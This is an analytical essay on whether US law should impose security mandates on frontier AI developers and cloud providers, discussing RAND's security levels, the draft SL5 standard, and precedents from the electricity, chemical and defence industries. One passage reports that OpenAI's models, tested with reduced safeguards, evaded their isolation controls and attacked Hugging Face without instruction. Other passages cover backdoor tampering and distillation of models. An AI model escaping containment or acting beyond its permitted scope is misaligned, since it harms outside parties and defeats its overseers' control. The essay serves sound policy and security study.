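# Should Governments Require AI Developers and Cloud Providers to Meet Security Standards?

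## What needs protecting and why the market may not protect it

A security standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of protections that someone can use to check a company that builds or hosts AI models. Some standards list specific protections, such as guards at the door of a server room. Others specify a result, such as being able to keep out a criminal gang, and let the company choose how to achieve it. A standard becomes a mandate when a law requires companies to meet it and penalises those that do not. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, that the US government already imposes such mandates on the nuclear, electricity and health care industries. People disagree about whether AI companies should face them too.

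A security mandate for AI could apply to two kinds of company. Frontier developers train models at or near the current limit of capability, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, but a law needs a more precise test than "near the highest level". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train, and legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. That same September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.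 Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather define the covered companies by their annual spending on AI research or computing. Regulating by company also looks better for security, because spies and thieves target staff, buildings and networks, which belong to a company rather than to any one model.

### What model weights are and where they sit

A language model produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called the model weights, encode nearly everything the model can do.

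The weights are also expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND, someone who has copied the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). An engineer can memorize the architecture, and the thief might work it out from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions and without anyone monitoring its use.

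A developer cannot recall a copy of its model's weights once it has leaked. RAND counts one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies of these open-weight models. The argument about theft therefore concerns developers that keep their weights private.

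Keeping them is harder than locking up a file, because the weights have to be in use to be worth anything. RAND lists five settings that need protection:

- training, when the weights are still changing
- research, when staff modify and study a trained model
- internal deployment, when the developer's own employees use it
- public deployment, when customers send requests over the internet and get answers back
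- on-premises deployment, when another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

In public deployment, customers never have direct access to the weights, but every server that answers a request must have it, and the service has to stay online. The weights are easier to defend because the files are very large (terabytes for a frontier model), which makes copying slow and easier to notice. Most uses also do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind narrow software interfaces that pass requests through and resist copying.

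Besides weights, attackers may want to steal research know-how, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover this know-how. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Know-how is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation at a conference. A rival can also learn from a model's answers without breaking into any system. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude model. A standard that covered only the storage of weights would not address either problem.

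### Who controls the security of a rented data centre

Most frontier models run, at least in part, on a cloud provider's machines, so the provider and the developer share responsibility for security. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* describes how Amazon's cloud business divides that responsibility with its customers. AWS is responsible for the host operating system (the software that divides one physical machine among customers), the layers beneath it, and the physical security of the building. The customer is responsible for its own operating system, applications, security patches and firewall settings. Each must train its own employees. The customer is responsible for less when it uses services that AWS manages more fully.

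Roughly, a frontier developer's cloud provider controls the buildings, the hardware and the systems that check who is signing in, while the developer controls its staff, its code and the credentials (passwords, keys and permissions) it hands out. An attacker needs a weakness on only one side. If a developer's engineer gives away a password, even the best physical security does not help, because the attacker signs in as a legitimate customer. If the provider's host software has a flaw, even careful engineers at the developer may never notice the intrusion.

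Developers cannot yet use encryption to avoid having to trust their cloud providers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for withstanding attacks by the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host machine's processor, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks on the chip. Whoever runs the building and the host machine could therefore still do harm, so a mandate that bound only developers would leave part of the defence to their private contracts with providers.

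### Three harms a standard could address

Theft and tampering are the most familiar threats. Theft gives an enemy the model. A tamperer corrupts the weights or the training data so that the model carries a hidden behaviour, which a later signal triggers. The developer's customers then rely on a model that someone else has altered, and they may have no way to tell.

A developer's own systems can also harm outsiders. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In its policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, that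 they got around the controls meant to isolate them, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The third harm can occur without an attacker. When many companies rent from the same provider, one fault can stop all of them at once, as outages at Amazon and Microsoft showed in October 2025. This concentration risk grows as hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on AI models hosted by a handful of US firms.

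One standard will not easily cover all three. Security engineers usually sort their aims into confidentiality (no unauthorised reading), integrity (no unauthorised changes) and availability (the system works when needed), and Thiergart and colleagues do the same. Theft, tampering and outages each fit one of these aims. The Hugging Face breach fits badly, because the aims concern the company's own assets and the victim was someone else. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against spies to work against it too, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

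The aims can also conflict. RAND recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, since every copy is another target. But a rule against outages gives developers a reason to keep spare copies in other places that can take over when one fails.

### From promises to licences

The weakest form of government pressure is to ask for voluntary commitments. Several leading developers have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. These frameworks have no legal force, and Mitch and colleagues found notable differences in how the companies measure capability, when they would tighten security, and which controls they plan to add.

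A legal duty to publish a security plan goes further. The company still writes the plan, but customers, journalists and regulators can then hold the company to it. How much this achieves depends on whether the law also punishes a company that departs from its plan.

Governments can also set security conditions as customers. Under FedRAMP, the US authorisation programme for cloud services, providers must meet security conditions before federal agencies may use their services. Any company can avoid the conditions by not selling to the government, which limits how demanding they can be. Mitch and colleagues warn that developers may stay away if the conditions are too strict. But losing public contracts could hurt a company more than a fine if it earns much of its income from them, so the order from weak to strong is only approximate.

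Binding standards with audits apply to every company above some threshold, whether or not it deals with the government. An independent auditor examines each company's security, and a regulator can order repairs, impose fines or suspend operations.

A licence requires a company to get permission before it operates, as operators of US nuclear power plants must, whereas a binding standard lets it operate until a regulator finds fault with it. Licensing is the most contested form of requirement in the United States. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Four months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's framework a de facto licensing system, though the framework's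 text was not yet public. Companies that need the government's goodwill may feel obliged to follow a framework even if it is officially voluntary.

### Why a company might rationally underspend

The economic case for a mandate rests on an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $400 million on better security, which would lower the chance of its model being stolen by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for instance through cyberattacks that the thief carries out with the model.

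The company multiplies the 10% cut in risk by its own loss of $2 billion and finds that the protection is worth $200 million to it. That is half the price, so it declines. If it counted everyone's losses, which total $22 billion, the protection would be worth $2.2 billion, more than five times the price. The company did its sums correctly, but it included only the losses it would bear itself.

Let *p* be the reduction in the chance of theft, *L* the company's loss, *E* the loss to everyone else and *C* the cost of protection. The company buys protection when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, but society as a whole gains when *p* × (*L* + *E*) is greater than *C*. A mandate is useful only when *C* falls between those two amounts, which are $200 million and $2.2 billion in the example. The company would buy cheaper protection without a mandate, and more expensive protection would cost society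 more than it saves.

The example's conclusion would hold even if the estimate of harm to outsiders were much too high. With the other figures unchanged, any harm to outsiders above $2 billion would justify the purchase. The conclusion is much more sensitive to whether the protection works. If the required controls cut the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10, they would be worth $220 million in total, less than their $400 million cost, and the mandate would waste money. The cost figure also has to include delay. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow down even rich developers and help competitors abroad. In the example, a delay that cost more than $1.8 billion would wipe out the gain.

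The real values of *p* and *E* are unknown. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little precedent for a private company's security lapse seriously harming society, and they expect policy to depend on how policymakers perceive the risk. But Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, hold that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

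Competition can also keep developers from adopting security measures that would pay for themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two rival developers would each gain $100 million from a security programme, but the programme would delay their next models, and a developer that delays alone would lose $300 million in sales to the other. If both adopt it, each gains $100 million. If only one does, it loses $200 million overall and its rival gains $300 million. Each company is better off skipping the programme whatever its rival does, so both skip it and each forgo $100 million.

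A rule that binds both companies removes the dilemma, and both should welcome it. Mitch and colleagues describe the same pressure in the industry, citing former employees of frontier developers who said safety and security were treated laxly because of a wish not to slow down. They add that common requirements can ease this pressure if companies trust that their peers face them too. OpenAI's October blueprint, in which it asks governments to require developers and the services that host models to secure the systems they control, is at least consistent with this. But OpenAI could also favour such rules out of self-interest, since Mitch and colleagues note that stringent standards may favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out.

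The race argument is weaker when applied to foreign competition, because a US rule does not bind Chinese developers. The rule could put US companies on an equal footing with one another and still cause them to fall behind foreign competitors. Supporters of a mandate can answer that a lead is worth little if a competitor can steal the technology behind it.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

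Companies already have strong reasons to guard their weights, which are almost all they own. When Anthropic had only about 300 employees, VentureBeat reported that its security chief spent more time on protecting Claude's weights than on anything else. The invented example may also understate the private loss. If a theft cost the company $5 billion instead of $2 billion, the protection would be worth $500 million to the company, which would buy it without being required to by law. If the thief is a commercial rival or a gang that plans to sell the model, I see no reason to assume a large gap between what the company loses and what it should spend.

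The argument is weaker when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. A state that quietly uses a stolen model for its own cyber operations takes no customers away, so the developer may lose very little while the public loses a great deal. Such services are also the most expensive attackers to keep out.

A second reply is that the companies have the money and the expertise, and that governments mostly do not. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* reports that in a recent security drive, more than 250 people at the company used its latest models to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring in researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, for the next round. No law required either step. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are sympathetic to some regulation, say the government lacks technical expertise in this area. A regulator that knows less than the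 companies may demand the wrong things.

But expertise does not prevent ordinary mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left material about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. The same month, according to the OECD monitor, a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These reports concern documents and code, not model weights, and Fortune adds that Google and other large firms have made similar mistakes. The reports support outside checks more than detailed government instructions. OpenAI gives another reason for such checks when it cautions on its own page that marking a weakness as completed does not mean anyone has independently verified the repair.

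The most serious alternative to a mandate is liability. If developers must pay for the harm that follows from their poor security, the externality shrinks, and they can still choose their own controls. SB 1047 contained a version of this. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to do so.

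Liability can work even if it makes a company pay for only part of the harm to others. In the invented example, the company would buy the protection if it expected to pay more than a tenth of the $20 billion that falls on others, because its own expected loss from a theft would then exceed $4 billion. Insurance could strengthen the effect, because an insurer that would have to pay for a theft has reason to inspect the developer's defences and charge more for weak ones. It can also change its demands faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

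A developer would probably not expect to pay even a tenth when the thief is a state. RAND's experts said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public, and the victims of a later cyberattack would have to show that a stolen model made it possible. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit works least well for the largest harms. Insurers have trouble pricing the risk because they set prices from past losses, and there are few such losses for AI. If a case did reach court, the court would need a way to judge whether the developer took reasonable care, and a written standard could provide one even if no law made it compulsory.

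## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard: what a rule could demand

Courts and regulators already have many written cybersecurity standards to choose from. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), for example, recommends that developers guard unreleased weights with existing frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. But general frameworks increasingly let each company set its own security goals. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* points out that two companies can then reach very different conclusions about what counts as secure. That does little harm when a company risks only its own money, but with frontier models much of the loss could fall on others.

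### A scale built around the attacker

RAND's researchers began by interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists, and compiling 38 ways to steal model weights, which they call attack vectors. They include tricking an employee out of a password, bribery, reading a machine's electromagnetic emissions and armed break-in. RAND generally included a method only if attackers had already used it or most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

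The researchers then divided attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each grade, and RAND used the scores to decide at which level a defence becomes necessary. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, should stop attackers of the matching grade and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of one operation, at most | Some measures added |
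|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Sign-in with a second proof of identity, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, a programme against insider threats |
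| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption that protects weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

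RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so a leading AI company could easily be the target of one.

A law could use this scale to name the attacker a company must be able to stop, or to list the measures the company must take. The first approach is hard to enforce because a company with no known thefts may have excellent defences or may have failed to detect one. An auditor can check a list much more easily, but a company can complete most of it and still be vulnerable. RAND stresses that heavy spending against hackers does not make up for weak protection against bribery or burglary. It also says its lists are meant to inform security teams and are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Mitch and colleagues addressed the missing checks and penalties in a later study for RAND.

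The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the levels above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. A legislature could therefore write SL2 and most of SL3 into law without much technical controversy, but to go higher it would have to take sides in a dispute among specialists.

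### Inside the SL5 standard

The most ambitious attempt to write requirements for the top of the scale comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, version 0.1, as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls leave details blank, such as which devices must prove their identity before they connect. The draft fills in such details and adds guidance for 43 controls in 10 families. This format would suit a regulator because high-security organisations already use the catalogue. NIST is also preparing supplements for AI systems, but its January 2026 outline for one of them, covering AI that makes predictions, is far below SL5 because it is written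 for systems where a breach would have only a "moderate" impact.

Thiergart and colleagues begin with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to change. A developer cannot, for example, add a security feature to a chip that already exists. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. It chose the date with automated AI research in mind, which OpenAI has said it expects by 2028. The draft has 43 requirements but leaves out most ordinary controls, which later versions will take from existing government baselines. A company that met all 43 would therefore still not have reached SL5.

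One of the controls caps the speed at which data can leave. The weights stay in an enclave, an isolated group of machines in one building, and hardware limits the outgoing flow. As a hypothetical example, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes per second. Copying them out would take nearly eight months, compared with less than half an hour over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second. The cap would still let through more than 15,000 words of text every second, enough for a good deal of research. It is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the thief. But it depends on the weights being much larger than the output staff need, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, and they have not yet proposed a specific limit. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate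 work.

Another control limits who may enter the rooms where the protected systems run. Two staff with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times. Anyone without that clearance, including a supplier's technicians, needs a cleared escort, who logs what they do. The company screens people for the clearance using a disclosure form modelled on the government's and interviews with them and their references, and it repeats the screening every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a state's intelligence service. They suggest that companies may need government help, possibly including new legal powers, and they ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want. A mandate like this might therefore also have to give companies the legal powers to carry it out.

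A third control covers purchasing. The developer's contracts for AI chips must require, among other things, that the chips can stop the host machine from reading their memory. No developer can meet this requirement alone, because the manufacturer has to build the features into its designs years ahead. A law that imposed it on developers would in practice also place demands on Nvidia and its competitors, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Racks that hold the most sensitive systems also need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power.

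The draft is weakest on who verifies compliance. A company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its buildings comply, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A legislature that adopted the standard would need to add an independent audit.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

Most of these measures are designed to protect a large file. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's five grades of attacker to algorithmic know-how, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They count 44 attack vectors, six of which are specific to know-how, such as getting someone to reveal a secret in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from a former employee.

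A cap on outgoing data does not protect a secret that fits into a few sentences. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, can be described that briefly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Developers can keep weights off laptops, but researchers cannot do their work without knowing the techniques they are trying to improve.

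The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At the second of the five "insight security levels", teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised staff, and bans personal devices from AI research. At the fourth, the company separates compartments with encryption, restricts foreign travel and expects staff to report relationships. The fifth ends remote work on protected ideas and adds on-site living quarters. Several of these rules intrude heavily on the private lives of employees who have done nothing wrong.

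The benefit of such rules is also less certain than that of rules protecting weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen technique, though it can then improve every model they build. Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which ideas deserve protection, which makes the upper levels a poor basis for a uniform legal duty. The lower levels are a better basis because they cost little and the experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and departing staff.

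### What developers promise

Developers have already used RAND's scale in their own policies, though at lower levels than the SL5 Task Force has in mind. In 2025 Nevo, RAND's lead author, complained in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind says it updated its policy on 17 April 2026. The company now promises "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes as SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. The company has separate security provisions for models that could speed up AI research.

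Anthropic's policy shows more clearly why voluntary promises have limits. The company once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic still requires protection against insiders and includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Recommending a level to everyone is much weaker than promising to meet it. But Anthropic's reasoning also supports a mandate, because a law could require competitors to match its commitments.

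OpenAI's policy in 2025 contained even less that could be checked. Nevo found no concrete security measures or benchmarks in it, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what level a company has reached. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025), the lead author of the SL5 standard, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She said that no company states its level publicly and that the estimate was her own. A mandate with audits would at least replace such guesses with evidence.

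### What thieves have taken so far

Few thefts are publicly known. The only known leaks of model weights are those of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Thiergart recounts that a Chinese engineer left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The other known incidents are the extraction from Claude that Anthropic alleges and Anthropic's accidental exposure of its own documents and code.

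None of these is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a foreign state. That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A company that found an intruder would also have commercial reasons not to disclose it unless the law required it to.

The record supports some parts of a mandate better than others. The Google case is an example of the insider threat that SL3 should address, and the exposed documents show the need for the basic discipline of SL1 and SL2. The case for SL4 and SL5 has to rest on what states can do and how much they would gain.

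### Protecting a model that people use every day

SL5, the strictest level, may not be achievable. In 2024 RAND said that it was "currently not possible" and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question whether a developer could run models for users at all under SL5.

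In the draft, she and her colleagues respond by protecting a smaller part of a developer's work. Their SL5 network has no outside connections and is used for training, research and internal work. They expect research inside the company to account for a growing share of a frontier model's value, so a developer could isolate its most important work and still sell other models to the public.

This leaves a gap, because a thief will go for the copies on the servers that answer customers' requests. The cap on outgoing data cannot protect those copies. If an enclave served the public and sent out 100 billion tokens a day (another invented figure), that would be about 400 gigabytes of text, and a cap loose enough to allow it would also let the whole 2-terabyte model leave in five days. SL5 in its present form can therefore protect a model that the developer has not released, but not one in daily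 public use.

New hardware might eventually help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes devices that would physically protect weights, though it ranks defence against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in the field. Nevo wants the US government to start with small pilot facilities and then build full-scale secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He argues for having the tools ready, even if they aren't all used at once.

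If a law required developers to meet SL5 today, they could comply only by shutting down their most capable systems. But a law could reasonably require them to prepare for SL5 in ways an auditor could check, such as choosing suitable sites and writing security features into their next chip contracts.

### The price of isolation

Even where strict isolation is possible, it slows people down. Researchers inside the enclave may not write and run code interactively, because every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. When a transfer exceeds the cap, staff must carry the data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training one model across several distant data centres infeasible, and they ask for better ideas. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that greatly hinder productivity and collaboration.

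The draft keeps the strictest zone small to limit the damage. AI systems can run experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments where code needs less human review. Developers can also put off much of the cost. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a developer's head of security, gives the toy example of laying extra network cables now and leaving them unused.

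Waiting has its own risk, however. Someone must decide when to make the change, which then takes up to six months, and a theft during that time cannot be undone. But no one yet knows how much strict isolation would slow developers' work, so a legislature that required it now would be guessing. MATS, a research training programme, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap (a complete separation from outside networks) among the SL5 team's current projects. Thiergart herself warned that government-style compartments would reduce AI companies' productivity too much and that official clearances take too long. She also noted that developers depend heavily on foreign staff whom they cannot replace.

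### Rules for a moving target

A detailed rule can also go out of date before companies have finished complying with it. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly because nobody was sure how well those defences worked. The draft SL5 standard requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore also requires developers to hold new data in a separate area and invest in detection research. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise the draft significantly and invite evidence that would change its requirements.

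A statute that copied out the 43 controls would lock a first draft into law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that security regulation fall between broad principles and detailed rules, and that regulators draw on the expertise of the national security community. A legislature could, for example, specify the level of attacker that companies must withstand and let a technical body update the measures. The law would then go out of date more slowly, but its strength would depend on that body's competence and independence. The body would also have to work fast. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

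### Imitation and open models

Rivals can imitate a model through distillation, in which they send it many questions and train their own model on the replies. RAND includes this among its 38 attack vectors and recommends limiting how much each account can ask, starting at SL3. A rival can get around these limits by spreading its questions across many accounts, as Anthropic says Chinese companies did. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, but their isolated network helps only with models the public cannot use.

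Still, imitating a model is a worse option than stealing its weights. The imitator has to pay for its own training and learns only what the model's answers reveal, and the developer can close its accounts at any time. A thief with the weights has the whole model permanently. The slower route therefore reduces the value of guarding the weights but doesn't eliminate it.

Thiergart gives a different reply to people who say that China is catching up anyway. She argues that protection against tampering becomes more valuable as the gap narrows. If two countries are close to automating AI research, each has a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models, and even a short setback might decide the race. Her scenario is speculative, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how long a developer would need to recover.

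Open-weight models don't need protection from theft, so a mandate to prevent theft would burden only developers that keep their weights private, and a developer could avoid the expense by publishing. RAND believes the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it, which a security standard cannot settle. Open models also limit how long secrecy is worth paying for, because a thief gains only a year's advantage if an open model matches the stolen one a year later.

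Until they release a model, open-weight developers would also benefit from controls on training data and on who may change the weights, because these guard against tampering. If an attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training, publication spreads it to everyone who downloads the model.

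## Security mandates in electricity, chemicals and defence, and RAND's four designs for AI

A written standard changes little unless someone checks that companies follow it. The United States has tried several ways of checking in other industries, and Mitch and colleagues compared them to see what might suit AI. They say they studied seven regimes, though their list of case studies has eight entries. (A later table leaves out FedRAMP, which brings the number down to seven.)

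Mitch and colleagues could not tell which kind of regime protects best, because they found so little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Most of the evidence concerns adoption, meaning whether companies put the required measures in place, and some concerns cost. Adoption is a poor substitute for a count of successful attacks, but auditors can at least find out whether companies are ignoring a mandate, in which case it has certainly failed.

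### Power companies write their own rules

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. Utilities share power when demand is high, so trouble at one can spread to its neighbours. The blackout led to the creation of NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body that wrote voluntary reliability standards. According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies never fully followed the standards, and NERC had no authority to make them. It lobbied for that authority, and Congress granted it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, after a major blackout in 2003.

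The industry still writes the standards through NERC. One set, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), covers cyber and physical attacks on the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve each standard before it becomes binding. The commission can send a draft back but does not write standards itself. NERC and its regional bodies audit the power companies and propose fines, which the commission can review.

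The industry's own body concluded that voluntary standards fell short, which is good evidence that they did, but this history is much weaker evidence that binding standards work. Mitch and colleagues give no figures for NERC's audits, fines or costs, and they do not compare attacks on the grid before and after 2005. They do cite a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that found the industry's standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. Companies that must obey a standard have an obvious reason to write an undemanding one, although slow drafting could also explain the gap.

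### Chemical plants and a mandate that expired

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) were meant to stop anyone from stealing dangerous chemicals or sabotaging the plants that hold them. The government introduced them without waiting for a disaster.

A plant that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme. The department decided which plants were high-risk and sorted them into four tiers, with the strictest requirements for the top tier. Each high-risk plant then assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a plan for meeting 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling who gets in. Officials reviewed the plan, often helped to improve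 it, and inspected the site.

CISA planned about 160 inspections a month, according to a notice reproduced in *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2023). That was enough to visit each of the programme's roughly 3,300 plants every 21 months on average. The agency also vetted about 9,000 names a month for links to terrorism.

The best figure on adoption comes from the Department of Homeland Security, which said that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60% under CFATS, as Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports. The department was estimating the success of its own program, and the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, quoted the figure in support of renewal. Nobody knows how many thefts or attacks the measures prevented. Still, the council's support for renewal suggests that chemical companies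 considered the program useful.

Their campaign failed. On 26 July 2023 Senator Rand Paul blocked a House bill to renew CFATS from passing by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The next day the Senate passed a defence bill and left for its summer recess without taking up the House bill, according to MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023). The legal authority ran out that day. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*, which dates the lapse from 28 July, the agency can no longer inspect plants or require them to carry out their security plans. In October 2025 Mitch and colleagues still listed the authority as expired.

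CISA continued to offer plants free advice through a voluntary programme, but told Congress that this was no substitute for the mandatory one, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023). It is hard to tell whether plants relaxed their security after the lapse, because inspectors lost their right to check.

An AI security law could easily lapse in the same way. Legislators who worry that a rule will go out of date often add an expiry date, and with AI they have good reason to worry. Guidance went out of date in the chemical programme too. GAO found in 2020 that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer considered it relevant. Legislators could put the expiry date on the technical requirements and make the regulator's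 authority to inspect permanent.

### Defence contractors and the limits of self-attestation

The US Defense Department gives its contractors a great deal of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that keep this information on their own systems to apply a list of NIST security controls. For years the department let them attest to their own compliance.

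In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were complying with the security requirements. For DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, dropped 17 for reasons such as expired contracts, and added one from an earlier audit. They examined the security controls of nine of the resulting ten contractors and found deficiencies at all nine.

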